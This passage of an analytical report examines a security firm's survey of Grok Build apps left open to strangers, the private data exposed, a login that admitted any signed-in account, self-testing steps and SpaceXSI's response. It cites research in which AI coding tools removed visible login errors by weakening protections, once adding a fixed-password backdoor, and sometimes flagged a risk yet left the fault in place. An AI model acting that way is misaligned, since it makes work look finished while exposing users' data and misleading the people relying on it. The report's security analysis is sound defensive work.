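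The remaining 5,980 addresses did not lead to a live app. Some creators had presumably taken their apps down or renamed them. Other addresses may never have belonged to an app and, like some of the Muse entries, may be left over from automated scanners. A dead address can't be used to determine which access setting the creator chose, so it makes sense to leave these addresses out when calculating the share of apps that were open. The 81.7% figure is the share of all addresses on the list where a stranger would have reached an open app.

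Some press accounts confused the addresses tried with the live apps. The summary of 凤凰网's article applied the 94.7% figure to the 43,551 addresses tried, although the article itself also gave the number of live apps. Cornelißen wrote in his subheading that 95% of the apps people had built and published with Grok were open. This is also too broad, because Claroc could count only the apps it found, but his article gives the correct base a few lines later.

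The figure of 35,578 also counts apps, not people, and one user may have published dozens, including abandoned versions of the same game. Because the researchers searched under grok.me, they would have missed apps published only on their creators' own domains. Businesses are more likely than hobbyists to own a domain, so some of the missing apps may be ones that employees use for work.

### How many held something private

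Claroc could count the open apps from the servers' replies alone, but it had to judge what the apps contained, so it gave estimates. About one in ten open apps, or about 3,560, held internal or sensitive information. Between 650 and 800 held private data. About 2%, or about 710, held material that Claroc rated high or critical in severity, though "about 2%" could mean 1.5% to 2.5%, or roughly 530 to 890 apps.

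The group of 3,560 is the broadest and presumably includes the other two. Those two are almost the same size, since 650 to 800 apps make up 1.8% to 2.2% of the open ones, and they may consist largely of the same apps. But an app containing a confidential sales plan could rate high without exposing anyone's personal details, and a sports club's list of first names could count as private data without rating high. Claroc's estimates point to some 700 or 800 worrying apps if the two groups are the same, and up to about 1,500 if they don't overlap at all.

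According to Cornelißen, Claroc projected the range of 650 to 800 from a sample. Neither he nor The Hacker News nor Popular AI gave the size of that sample or explained what made an app "high" or "critical". It is still possible to work out how large a sample the range would need. Suppose the reviewers picked apps at random from all the open ones, and the range is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that the method produces a range containing the true number 95 times out of 100. The required sample is then

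n = 1 / [ (h / 1.96)² / (p(1 − p)) + 1/N ],

where N is the 35,578 open apps, p is the share with private data (0.0204, from the middle of the range) and h is half the width of the range as a share of the open apps (0.00211). The answer is about 11,600 apps, or a third of all the open ones.

Probably nobody reviewed that many by hand. Either the range is a looser kind of estimate, or the reviewers drew their sample from a smaller group, such as the apps the model flagged. If the model flagged 3,560 apps, a random sample of about 1,000 of them would give a range of the same width, and a small team could review that many in a few days.

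But checking only flagged apps reveals the model's false alarms and not the apps it missed. To find those, reviewers would also have to check some of the roughly 32,000 apps that the model had passed as harmless. If they checked 300 of these and found no private data, they could conclude, at the same level of confidence, only that the true rate was below about 1%, so the model could still have missed up to 320 apps. The number with private data could therefore be well above 800 even if the reviewers correctly judged every app they checked.

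### The apps most likely to be missing

An app that nobody has opened leaves no record in DNS, and restricted apps tend to have fewer visitors. A game that its maker posts on X may draw players through hundreds of resolvers, while an app set to "Only you" has one visitor, who may use the same one or two networks every day. Claroc's list therefore probably contains too few restricted apps, so 94.7% is probably too high an estimate for all live apps.

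Claroc found about 18 open apps for every restricted one. If an open app was twice as likely as a restricted one to appear on the list, the true ratio was 9 to 1, and 90% of live apps were open. If it was five times as likely, 78% were open. The count of 35,578 doesn't depend on these assumptions, since apps that Claroc missed can only add to it.

Popular AI pointed out that the total number of Grok projects is unknown. Many stay in the chat where Grok made them, so the survey can't show what share of Grok Build's users put anything at risk.

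These counts allow a rough estimate of how often people with something to protect left their app open, which the share of open apps alone can't show. If the 1,993 restricted apps and the 3,560 open apps with internal or sensitive content all held something worth protecting, then 64% of the apps worth protecting were open. Counting only the 710 open apps with the most serious material gives 26%, which is probably too low because it compares the worst open apps with restricted apps of every kind.

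Both figures would be lower if Claroc missed many restricted apps. If an open app was five times as likely as a restricted one to be on the list, they would drop to 26% and 7%. Some of these creators will also have left their apps open on purpose. The range is too wide to determine how much harm the preselected setting did, but even the 7% figure means about one such app in fourteen was open to strangers.

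### When only the first page loads

Claroc counted an app as open if its first page loaded without sign-in, but such an app can still keep its data safe. Some Grok apps have their own login, so a stranger may see only two sign-in buttons. Such an app is presumably among the 35,578, because Grok's server sent the page to someone who hadn't signed in. The login may protect the data well, or it may let in anyone with a Google account, as it did in one of Claroc's own test apps, and it's impossible to tell which from a single visit.

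The researchers could have learned more by signing in, but they say they did not sign in to other people's apps, change any data there or use the passwords they found. They tried adding, editing and deleting records only in the two apps they had built themselves. As Popular AI noted, it is therefore not known how many of the other apps would also have let a visitor change records. Stopping there was reasonable, because deleting a shift from a real rota as a test could leave a workplace short of staff and may also be illegal in many countries.

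The first page can also fail to reveal private data. An app may open on a welcome screen and keep its staff list behind a menu, or its database may have been empty on the day of the visit and filled up the following week. Claroc's estimates of private data could miss both kinds of app. The screening may have caught some of the first kind, though, because the code an app sends to the browser often includes text for screens the visitor hasn't opened.

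### Claroc's commercial interest and the lack of a second count

According to Cornelißen, Claroc's report ends by advertising the company's own services, though it also sets out its method openly.

Claroc's count of open apps deserves more trust than its estimates of what was in them. A server either sends a page or demands a sign-in, so anyone with a list of the addresses could have checked the count on the day it came out, and inventing it would have been a considerable risk for little gain. Deciding whether a price list is "internal" or a shift roster "critical" takes more judgment, and Claroc, which sells protection, benefits if the answer sounds alarming. In its favour, Claroc said plainly that most of the apps were harmless, and it put the serious cases at about one in fifty.

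Nobody appears to have published a second count. News articles in several languages, including *Grok-Apps offen* (Januschewsky, 2026), repeat Claroc's figures, so their agreement doesn't confirm the count. SpaceXSI's reported reply did not dispute the numbers. The company also took down all 24 staff apps, which it is unlikely to have done if they had required sign-in.

Another team with access to a DNS archive could repeat most of the survey. Its results would differ somewhat, because the staff apps are gone and some other creators will have closed theirs after reading the news. A second list would also make it possible to estimate how many apps Claroc missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose the new team found 30,000 hostnames through a different archive, and 20,000 of them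 were already on Claroc's list. If Claroc had found that same two thirds of all hostnames, there would be about 65,400 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because a popular game is likely to appear in both archives and a little-used rota in neither.

SpaceXSI could get the answer without any of this, because its servers must store each app's access setting in order to enforce it.

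## Judging what the open apps gave away

Claroc rated about one open app in fifty as high or critical severity, but the harm from those apps varied widely. A competitor who reads a sales plan gains an advantage that fades within months, whereas a patient can't make a diagnosis private again after strangers have read it. The seriousness of an exposure depends mostly on whether the material identifies a person, whether anyone can change it afterwards, and whether it helps an intruder reach something else.

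### The staff apps

The apps that employees of SpaceXSI and X had built were mostly for sales. One contained a confidential onboarding plan for a new hire on the team that sells to large companies. According to Januschewsky, it included the addresses of internal systems. An attacker who knows what the systems are called can build a convincing copy of a login page and email the link to staff. New employees are good targets because they don't yet know what the real pages look like. The addresses alone don't give anyone access, and many company systems accept connections only from devices on the company's own network.

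Another app showed a sales territory map with 594 "strategic accounts", meaning important customers or companies that SpaceXSI hoped to win. The map also showed the deals that sales staff were working on. A rival AI company could have used it to see which customers were close to signing and make them a better offer. The information becomes less useful as deals close or fall through. Its exposure would mainly harm SpaceXSI, though some of the 594 may not have wanted anyone to know they were considering buying AI.

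X's staff had put up eight advertising proposals, one of them addressed to a US federal agency and marked confidential. Because X wrote the proposal, the marking was almost certainly an ordinary commercial label rather than the lowest level of classified information in the United States, which is also called "Confidential". Advertising is eventually meant to be public, so a stranger would mostly have learned of the plans early. If the proposals contained prices, other advertisers could also have used them to bargain with X.

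Popular AI also mentions campaign reports. These usually record how many people saw an advertisement and how many clicked on it, and the advertiser has as much reason as X to keep those results private.

The examples in the press are all business documents, not Grok users' chats or X users' private messages. The staff apps therefore appear to have embarrassed the company more than they endangered its customers.

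### Thirty other organisations

Claroc also found internal data from 30 other organisations it could identify. Of these, 26 have more than 1,000 employees, and six are in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. The Hacker News reported that the organisations' fields included construction, energy, healthcare and defence.

Large organisations weren't necessarily more careless than small ones. A researcher can easily identify an app that contains a famous company's name or logo, but might never work out which café a list of five first names belongs to. Thirty is therefore a minimum, and it is small compared with the roughly 3,560 open apps that Claroc thought held internal or sensitive material.

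An organisation's data can also end up in an app that its own staff didn't build. A consultant might have made a planner for a client, or a supplier might have uploaded the client's price list. Even if an employee did build the app, she could have used a personal Grok account, leaving the security department no obvious way to notice.

Other app builders had produced similar exposures before Grok Build existed. In May, the Israeli security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Claroc reported a much higher share for Grok, about one in ten, but its category was broader and the two firms may have counted different things. Employees were putting internal documents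 online with several companies' tools, but the comparison can't establish that Grok's users did so more often.

Claroc withheld the names of the 30 organisations, according to Cornelißen. It had good reason to, because most of the apps were still online and strangers could have used the names to search for them. But without the names, a nurse or an engineer can't find out whether their employer is among the 30 unless the employer says so, and journalists can't ask the organisations to confirm anything.

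Tesla may be an exception. henry reported that a scorecard from a Tesla service centre had exposed the names of 22 technicians along with their productivity and bonuses. Musk runs Tesla, but it is a separate company from SpaceXSI. henry's report is hard to reconcile with Cornelißen's statement that Claroc named none of the others, unless henry recognised the company from a screenshot or Claroc treated Tesla separately. Neither Cornelißen nor Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) mentions the scorecard. If the report is accurate, the technicians have more reason to be upset than Tesla, because their colleagues could compare bonuses and that can't be undone.

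### Patients, staff and job applicants

The most serious examples involve people who probably had no part in publishing the app. They never saw the access setting, and most would not have known the app existed.

The briefing on a patient in intensive care contained laboratory results, imaging findings and the patient's ventilator status. Exposing this information is serious because it is intimate and permanent, and because someone on a ventilator cannot object, even though it would not help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the briefing named the patient. Leaving out the name would help, but a relative or neighbour who knows the patient's age, hospital and week of admission might still recognise them.

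Medical exposure may have gone well beyond this one person. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) gives a much larger number of medical records, but neither Cornelißen nor Radar Digital repeats it. The headline's mention of a Navy contractor is consistent with Claroc's statement that some of the organisations work in defence. Until a second account supports the medical figure, the single briefing is the safer example.

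A hospital group's searchable list of more than 3,500 employees is less personal. Many hospitals publish their doctors' names, and a name alone does little damage. The list is useful to a criminal because it is complete. Someone who calls a ward and asks for a nurse by name sounds like a colleague, and someone with the whole list can send a fake login page to everyone at once.

The size of the list matters more than one might expect. Suppose each person who receives the fake page has only a one in 1,000 chance of typing in a password, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 3,500 employees does so is

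1 − 0.999³⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

For the five people at the café, it would be about 0.5%. An attacker often needs only one working account to get started, so a long list of dull information can be more dangerous to an organisation than a short list of sensitive facts. The calculation assumes the attacker has everyone's email address or can work it out, which is easy if the hospital builds addresses from names.

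Some open apps contained job applicants' names and email addresses, according to 凤凰网. *Grok Build : plus de 35 000 applications IA accessibles sans authentification* (Souissi, 2026, Le Monde Informatique) describes a transport company's recruitment database of more than 1,000 people, which may be the same example. A swindler could pose as the company's recruiter and ask these people for bank details or a training fee. They would have little reason to be suspicious, because they had applied to the company. An applicant can change her email address, with some trouble, but if her current employer discovers that she was looking for another job, she can't undo that.

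Unlike these lists, a fire department's shift board showed who was working at that moment, so a visitor could learn when a particular firefighter was away from home or when a crew was short-staffed. An out-of-date board is much less useful to a stranger, so closing the app would end most of the danger, although someone who had copied the board every day for a month would know the shift pattern.

A stranger who could change the board might do more harm than one who could only read it, but Claroc tested changes only in its own apps.

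### Passwords in the code

A contractor's timesheet app contained 18 accounts with their passwords in plain text. Claroc found them in program code that the app sent to every visitor's browser, so it did not have to break into a database.

A web app runs partly on a server and partly in the visitor's browser. The server must send the browser a full copy of the code that runs there, so the visitor can read that code. Current desktop browsers have a menu, usually called "developer tools", that lists the files a page has loaded and lets anyone search them for a word such as "password". Encrypting the connection protects the code only from people between the server and the browser. Many apps also compress their code by removing spaces and shortening variable names, which makes it harder to read but leaves a password intact.

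The café example shows how such a fault could arise. Suppose the manager tells Grok to put a password on the rota and gives it one for each of her colleagues. The simplest program that appears to do this sends the browser a page with a password box, the five passwords and an instruction to show the rota if the visitor types one of them. The manager tries a wrong password and gets an error, then tries a correct one and sees the rota, so she would conclude that it works. But a stranger can read all five passwords in the page's code, and if the phone numbers are also there, he can read them without entering a password.

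A sound version keeps the passwords on the server. The browser sends what the visitor typed, and the server sends the rota only if the password is correct. A careful developer also stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. The server hashes what the visitor typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

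Putting password hashes in the browser's code instead of the passwords themselves would not have been enough. A stranger could copy the hashes and try out guesses on his own computer, where no server can stop him. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lower-case letters. At ten billion guesses a second, which is realistic for a fast type of hash, he could try them all in 21 seconds. With a deliberately slow type that allows 10,000 guesses a second, he would need about eight months.

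Programmers have made related mistakes for a long time. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software fault, has an entry for storing sensitive information in plain text where people outside the system's control might reach it. GCVE's *Cleartext Storage of Sensitive Information* links 1,155 vulnerabilities to that entry. One of them concerned Parse Server, a program that runs the server side of apps, which stored some users' passwords in plain text until version 4.5.0. An outsider still needed access to the stored data to read those passwords, whereas the timesheet app sent its passwords to anyone who opened the page.

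Exposed passwords are the easiest leak to repair, because a password, unlike a diagnosis, can be replaced in a minute. They are also the most likely to lead to further harm. A stranger with a colleague's password might be able to change the hours that determine the colleague's pay. Many people reuse passwords, and criminals routinely try stolen ones on email accounts, which they can use to reset the passwords to other accounts. Souissi reported that some of the plain-text passwords Claroc found belonged to administrator accounts, which usually have more privileges than ordinary ones.

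Security Magazine reported on an earlier leak of patient records from Office 365 and Google G Suite accounts. One of the developers' errors was writing login credentials into program code instead of keeping them in the server's settings. An app that holds no medical data may therefore still contain a login that gives access to it.

Because Claroc did not try these passwords, it could not tell whether they still worked or opened anything besides the timesheets. Removing a password from the code would not protect the employee from someone who had already saved the page, so she would have to change it everywhere she used it.

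### Whether anyone else collected the data

Claroc's findings show that strangers could read this material, but not that any did apart from Claroc's own researchers. On 12 November, Popular AI said it was unknown whether any others had.

SpaceXSI could answer part of the question if it keeps records of visits to published apps. A person or program that collected Grok apps in bulk would appear as one visitor loading thousands of unrelated pages, as Claroc's survey presumably does. A criminal who opened only the hospital list would look the same as a nurse checking it from home. The timesheet's login records, if it has any, would help even less, because they would not distinguish an employee from a stranger using that employee's password.

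The lack of reported misuse in the first days is weak evidence that nobody misused the data. A criminal who copied the applicants' addresses in September might not write to them until the new year, and a victim who received a convincing message would have no reason to connect it with Grok. The danger also continued after Claroc's report. According to Januschewsky's account of 13 November, other users' open apps had stayed online after SpaceXSI removed those of its own staff, and by then anyone could read how Claroc had found the open apps.

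The accounts that Cornelißen, Radar Digital and 凤凰网 published on 12 November contain no statement from an affected organisation or a regulator confirming an exposure. Claroc had only started writing to the organisations two days earlier, and a hospital that received its message would first have had to find out who built the app. Organisations can also report a breach to a regulator without announcing it. SpaceXSI's removal of the staff apps came closest to a confirmation, but it supports only Claroc's findings about SpaceXSI and X. Claroc is the only source for the findings about the hospital, the fire department and the contractor.

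## Testing whether an app's login keeps strangers out

Claroc's only evidence about Grok's logins comes from two apps it built itself, because it did not sign in to other people's apps. The researchers filled their two test apps with made-up data and published them with "Anyone with the link" still selected.

One app was a contact list, which Grok gave a database but no sign-in. The researchers opened it in a private browser window and added a row. According to The Hacker News, the next visitor saw that row, so it had been saved in the shared database, not just in the researchers' browser. Whether this is a fault depends on the app's purpose. A sign-up sheet for a street party should accept entries from anyone. But on the café's rota, a stranger could list his own phone number as a "new manager's" and wait for the staff to call.

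The other app was a customer list for a four-person sales team. This was an ordinary request, since xAI had suggested Grok for internal tools. The app had two sign-in buttons, "Continue with Google" and "Continue with X". The researchers signed in with a Google account that nobody had invited. They could see every customer, and they edited one record and deleted another.

Press accounts differ on whether anyone asked for the login. The Hacker News reported that Grok added the buttons on its own, but Cornelißen wrote that Grok built a team login on request. A creator who had asked for a team login would have more reason to rely on it.

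### A check that always passes

The fault is easiest to see in pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps in near-English. The wording below is invented, but the steps follow the order The Hacker News described.

```
when someone opens the customer list:
    visitor = sign in with Google or X
    add visitor to team
    if visitor is in team:
        show customers
    else:
        show "You are not on this team"
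```

Suppose a stranger named Max signs in. Google correctly confirms that he controls his account, and the next line adds him to the team as its fifth member. The program then finds Max on the team list and shows him the customers. The last line can never run, because anyone who signs in is added to the team before the program checks the list.

The fault shows up only when someone the app should refuse tries to get in. The creator won't find it by testing the app herself or with colleagues, because they are all supposed to have access.

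Grok may have put the steps in this order to avoid an error. A new app's team list is empty, so a program that only checks the list would lock out even the owner, and adding everyone who signs in makes that error go away. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) traces 100 of the 1,186 faults it reports to fixes of this kind, in which an AI coding tool removed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one app, the tool got around a login error by adding a second way in, with a fixed username and password. Grok may instead have followed the pattern of a shop or forum, where anyone who signs in is meant to become a member.

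In a corrected version, signing in never changes the team list. The owner's account goes on the list when she creates the app, and only she can add others.

```
when the server receives an invitation:
    visitor = account signed in for this request
    if visitor is the owner:
        add the invited account to team

when the server receives a request to read, add, edit or delete:
    visitor = account signed in for this request
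    if visitor is not in team:
        refuse and stop
    if visitor may not take this action:
        refuse and stop
    carry out the request
```

These checks have to run on the server because visitors control their own browsers. If the app only hides the "Delete" button from Max, he can still send the server the message the button would have sent. As Popular AI put it, authorization has to cover the underlying data as well as the screen.

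The server also has to repeat the check for every request. Suppose a saleswoman leaves the company at noon with the customer list still open on her laptop. If the app checked her membership only when she signed in that morning, she could keep editing records all afternoon. If it checks each request, her next click fails once the owner has removed her. The separate check on the action lets the owner decide, for example, that everyone may edit a customer record but only the owner may delete one.

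Changing the order of the steps may not fully fix the app. If the faulty version saved its team list, Max is still on it and will pass the corrected check. In that case, the owner also has to remove everyone she didn't invite.

A repair can also go too far and lock out the team. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) presents a test of how well large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind Grok's chat, repair 46 faults of this general kind from six applications. A repair has to stop the known attack and keep the application's normal functions working. A creator who asks Grok to fix a login should check both.

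For an app with four users, the easiest protection is still the "Invited users" setting.

### A test for people who don't program

Claroc advises organisations to test logins with an outside account, according to Cornelißen. A creator can do this in about 15 minutes with a second Google account that she has never invited to the app, or with help from a friend outside the team. She should test only an app that she owns or has permission to test.

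1. Before starting, write down what an outsider should be able to do. For a customer list, the answer is nothing.
2. Sign in as usual and add two made-up records, such as "Test One" and "Test Two".
3. Open the app's link in a private browser window, which doesn't carry over existing sign-ins. Without signing in, look for the records. If they appear, try to add a third, edit "Test One" and delete "Test Two".
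4. Close every private window, open a new one and sign in to the app with the outside account. Try the same four actions again, restoring the test records first if the earlier attempt changed them.
5. After each attempt, reload the app in the ordinary window to see whether the changes reached the shared data.
6. Ask a real member of the team to sign in and confirm that the app still works for them.
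7. Delete the made-up records, and remove the outside account from the team list if the app has added it.

The last step matters if the creator plans to repeat the test after fixing the app. If the faulty version saved the outside account as a member, that account will get in again even if the new code is correct.

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| Grok demands a sign-in or shows an error before the app loads | The access setting is keeping outsiders out. The test has not reached the app's own login. |
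| The signed-out visitor sees only sign-in buttons | The first screen is closed to people without an account. The outside account still has to try it. |
| The signed-out visitor sees the records | Anyone who finds the address can read them. |
| The app signs in the outside account but refuses to show the records | The app appears to check membership as well as identity. |
| The outside account sees the records | The login checks who visitors are but not whether they belong, as in Claroc's customer list. |
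| An outsider's change is still there after a reload | Strangers can alter the shared data. |
| An outsider's change disappears after a reload | The change was probably never saved, but the outsider could still read the records. |
| A real team member can't get in | The app is refusing the wrong people, perhaps because of a careless repair. |

If an outsider can read or change something they shouldn't, the creator should switch the app to "Only you" before asking Grok to fix the problem.

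A good result is less conclusive than a bad one, because the test uses the app's own buttons and an intruder can send requests directly to the server. An app might show Max a refusal message but still give him the customer list if he sends the server the right request. Finding that fault takes someone who can record the app's requests and resend them from the outside account. This extra check is worth doing for an app that holds medical or payroll data.

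The creator should also repeat the test whenever Grok changes the app. Deng and colleagues found 110 faults in which the coding tool had added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it. In one app, a new check covered the newly written functions but left 11 older ones unprotected. A customer list that passed the test could fail it after someone asks Grok to add an "Export" button.

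### When the database has the wrong rules

The membership fault also occurs in apps that use Supabase, a database service common among AI-built apps. In these apps the browser often connects directly to the database, which therefore has to restrict the rows each visitor can see, using rules called row-level security policies. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record from 2025, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, about sites made with the app builder Lovable. The policies on those sites were so weak that attackers could reach users' data without signing in.

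Abbi Labs' *Can any user add themselves to someone else's team?* (2026) explains how an app that has access rules can still expose data if one of them is wrong. The app keeps a table of memberships in which each row pairs a person with a team. The rules for the other tables let people see a team's data if they belong to it. But the rule for adding a membership checks only that the new row contains the visitor's own identity, not that the team has accepted him. Max can therefore add a row that pairs himself with the sales team, and the other rules then let him see its data.

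Claroc's customer list added the stranger automatically. Here, Max has to know the team's identifier and send the new row himself. If he only clicks through the app, he might see nothing, and the quarter-hour test would then pass an unsafe app. Abbi Labs, which sells security scans for AI-built apps, recommends reading the rule in the database and then trying to add one test account to another account's team. To fix the problem, it suggests letting only the server add members, after they accept an invitation, or letting only a team's owner add them.

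Supabase also offers tools that an AI model can use while building an app. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models build complete web apps, lists one that reports security problems such as missing row-level policies. That tool could catch a table that has no rules, but it might well miss the fault that Abbi Labs describes, because that table has a rule that looks sensible.

### How common such faults are in AI-built apps

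Outside scans have found many exposed apps, but they reveal little about how well logins keep strangers out, because they usually stop at the sign-in page. In May, Red Access found thousands of apps that anyone could open and that contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several of these exposures itself, including unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier.

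Deng and colleagues could look behind the login because they had the apps' code. They gathered 9,041 open-source apps that either Lovable or Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had written almost entirely, and picked 200 at random from the web apps among them that were online. AI auditors examined each app four times. Another AI agent then discarded the reports that didn't hold up, and two of the researchers reviewed the rest, keeping a fault only if both considered it exploitable.

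They found at least one fault in 182 of the 200 apps, or 91%. Broken access control, the broad category that includes Claroc's membership fault, affected 64% of the apps. Given the sample size, the share among similar apps is probably between 57% and 71%. About three quarters of the access-control faults were in code that runs on the server, where a creator who looks only at the screen won't see them.

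Applying the 64% to the open Grok apps would be a mistake because many of them are games with no private records to protect, and games made up only about 1% of the 9,041 apps. The figure is more relevant to Grok apps with accounts and a shared database, although even those may be much smaller than the typical app in that collection, which had more than 8,000 lines of code.

Laboratory tests can check whether an app is secure as well as whether it works. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started with 150 real security faults in existing software. For each fault, the researchers removed the surrounding code and asked an AI model to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. They did this at three sizes, removing a function, a whole file or a larger part of the program, which made 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and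 whether the original attack succeeded against it.

Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked. But the best of the six models, Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code in only 25.1% of the tasks. For access control, the six models averaged 18.3%. They did better at preventing memory errors, at 34.3%, because carefully written code usually includes checks for them anyway.

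Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to rules that nobody had stated. A program's code can show that a list has only ten entries, so a good model will avoid reading an eleventh, but the code doesn't show which four people belong to a sales team. Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from deployed apps, where more than half of the faults they found broke a security rule that the app needed but the user hadn't stated. Claroc's customer list doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because Grok wrote a membership check and then made it useless.

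The low scores also reflect how Wu and colleagues chose their tasks. Every task came from a place where an earlier version of the software had a security fault, and for most of them the researchers picked cases that were hard to repair. A model that fails four fifths of these tasks won't necessarily get four fifths of ordinary logins wrong.

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Vero and colleagues, is closer to what Grok Build does because each of its 392 tasks requires the complete server side of an application. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs from each model. People also write insecure code. Andročec cites a 2023 comparison in which GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, repeated known faults in about a third of cases but was not consistently worse than human developers. However, the maker of a Grok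 app may not have a colleague to review the code, as professional developers often do.

### Whether it helps to ask for security

A creator can ask Grok for a secure app, and experiments with other AI models suggest that this helps, though the wording matters. Andročec had Claude Code build six web apps twice, once from a plain description and once from the same description followed by a list of security requirements. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations that had led to 70 of the faults and ran each three times with several kinds of prompt.

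| Experiment | What the prompt added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andročec | A list of security requirements | 51 faults in six apps | 24 faults |
| Wu and colleagues (GPT-5.6-Sol) | One sentence asking for secure code | 24.7% working and secure | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | A request for code ready for production | Fault came back in 25.7% of runs | 11.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | A request to review the changes | 25.7% | 23.8% |
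| Deng and colleagues | Detailed technical instructions | 25.7% | 45.7% |

The improvement in Andročec's apps was greater than it appears from the totals, because all 13 faults he rated high or critical were in the apps built from plain descriptions. However, he tested only one model on six apps and built each version once, so the results could be partly due to luck.

The sentence that nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's score barely changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. According to Andročec, hints about possible vulnerabilities also made little difference on SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025.

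The detailed technical instructions made things worse. Deng and colleagues think the coding tool followed them too literally and used less judgment. A creator who doesn't program may therefore do better to state the rule she wants than to prescribe a method. For the customer list, she could write that only four named accounts may see or change anything, that the server must check this for every request, and that signing in must never make someone a member. Nobody has tested that wording on Grok, so she would still need to try signing in with an outside account.

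She should also read what Grok writes alongside the code, since it may mention a fault that Grok didn't fix. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a fault came back, the coding tool's output explicitly mentioned the risk, but the tool left the fault in place, often adding a warning or a comment instead of a repair.

The company behind an app builder can do more than any single user. When Deng and colleagues gave the coding tool a standing set of security instructions, the share of runs in which a fault came back fell from 25.7% to 11.9%, with no change to the user's prompt. SpaceXSI could add similar instructions to Grok Build, or supply a tested team login that Grok reuses instead of writing a new one for each app.

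### What two test apps reveal about Grok

Claroc's customer list is a single example, but it proves that Grok can produce a login that lets everyone in. That makes the outside-account test worthwhile for anyone who has built a similar app.

The contact list had no login to test, so the evidence about logins comes from only one of the two apps, which isn't enough to show how often the fault occurs. Claroc had a 10% chance of finding the fault at the first attempt if one in ten of Grok's team logins had it, and a 90% chance if nine in ten did. The result therefore makes a high rate more likely than before, but doesn't rule out a low one.

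Another request, or the same request on another day, might have produced a secure login. Deng and colleagues ran each combination of task and settings three times, and in 22% of the combinations the three runs did not all give the same result. Grok may vary in the same way, but none of these experiments included a Grok model, so they don't measure how much its results vary.

A modest experiment could estimate the share of Grok-built apps whose logins let strangers in, to within about ten percentage points. Someone could ask Grok for about 100 different apps that need a private team login, publish them with made-up data and try an outside account on each. A hundred different requests would be more useful than ten requests made ten times each, because apps built from the same request are likely to share the same faults. At fifteen minutes an app, one person could finish the testing in a little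 over three working days.

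## Reporting the exposure and SpaceXSI's response

Claroc first wrote to SpaceXSI on Sunday 8 November 2026. It used the address in the company's security.txt file, according to Cornelißen. Many companies put this file in a standard place on their website so that researchers know where to report security problems. On Monday Claroc reported 22 more apps built by staff of SpaceXSI and X. It found 24 in all, so the first message presumably named two. On Tuesday Claroc published its findings and began writing to the affected organisations itself.

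By then nobody at SpaceXSI had answered Claroc's messages, so, according to Januschewsky, someone at Claroc tagged Musk and Matt Palmer, a manager for Grok, on X.

Journalists had more success reaching the company, which gave one of them a statement. According to henry, it started taking staff apps down within hours of an email from Ars Technica. All 24 were soon offline. Claroc had reported the same number, so someone at SpaceXSI was probably working from Claroc's list, received through either the security address or a journalist. It is unknown whether the company also looked for staff apps that Claroc had missed.

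### SpaceXSI's three points

Reports in English, German and Chinese paraphrase the statement similarly. In them, SpaceXSI says that Grok apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its own staff's accounts default to "Only you". According to Radar Digital, the company was disputing the idea that Grok publishes apps automatically.

Claroc agrees with SpaceXSI that publishing is the creator's decision. This answers anyone who thought that Grok had put private chats online by itself. But "sharing" means deciding both whether to put the app online and who can open it, and a creator who leaves "Anyone with the link" selected may have thought about only the first.

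Publishing also takes several steps, so an accidental click is unlikely to publish an app. Claroc replied that the extra clicks protect nothing if "Anyone with the link" is already selected at the end. Claroc is right, because an extra step helps only if it draws attention to the mistake. Three more screens about the app's name and picture don't make a creator more likely to notice the access setting. Januschewsky thinks a longer procedure just gives people more time to stop paying attention. The café manager can also confirm repeatedly without telling Grok who her four colleagues are.

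The claim about staff accounts is harder to assess, because an outsider can't open one to check.

### If staff accounts did start at "Only you"

Januschewsky, an open critic of Musk, sees two explanations for the 24 open staff apps and considers both bad. Either employees deliberately made their sales plans public, or the setting was not what the company says it was.

Alternatively, SpaceXSI may have introduced the private setting for staff after some of these apps went online. The July beta seems to have published every app to an open link, and employees probably tried the tool before customers did. Some employees may have used personal accounts, which Grok would have treated like any customer's. X's employees may also have had different settings from SpaceXSI's.

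But if the company is right about all 24 apps, someone changed the setting each time, and the preselected option did not expose them. Most likely, a salesman wanted his team to see the territory map and found it quicker to choose "Anyone with the link" than to enter everyone's name. He would have made the same mistake as the café manager, assuming that only colleagues would see the address, even though he worked for the company that made the product.

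This would weaken Claroc's case against the preselected setting and strengthen its case against the searchable addresses. A private default can't help someone who deliberately changes it, but a plainer label or a link whose secret part never reaches DNS might.

The claim about staff accounts is also awkward for SpaceXSI. If it is true, the company gave its own employees a safer default setting than it gave the paying customer whose account Claroc used. SpaceXSI could reasonably defend the difference, since employees handle company secrets and most customers were making games. OpenAI also has stricter rules for large organisations than for individuals. But xAI had recommended the tool for internal business software, and customers who used it that way needed a private default for the same reason SpaceXSI's staff did.

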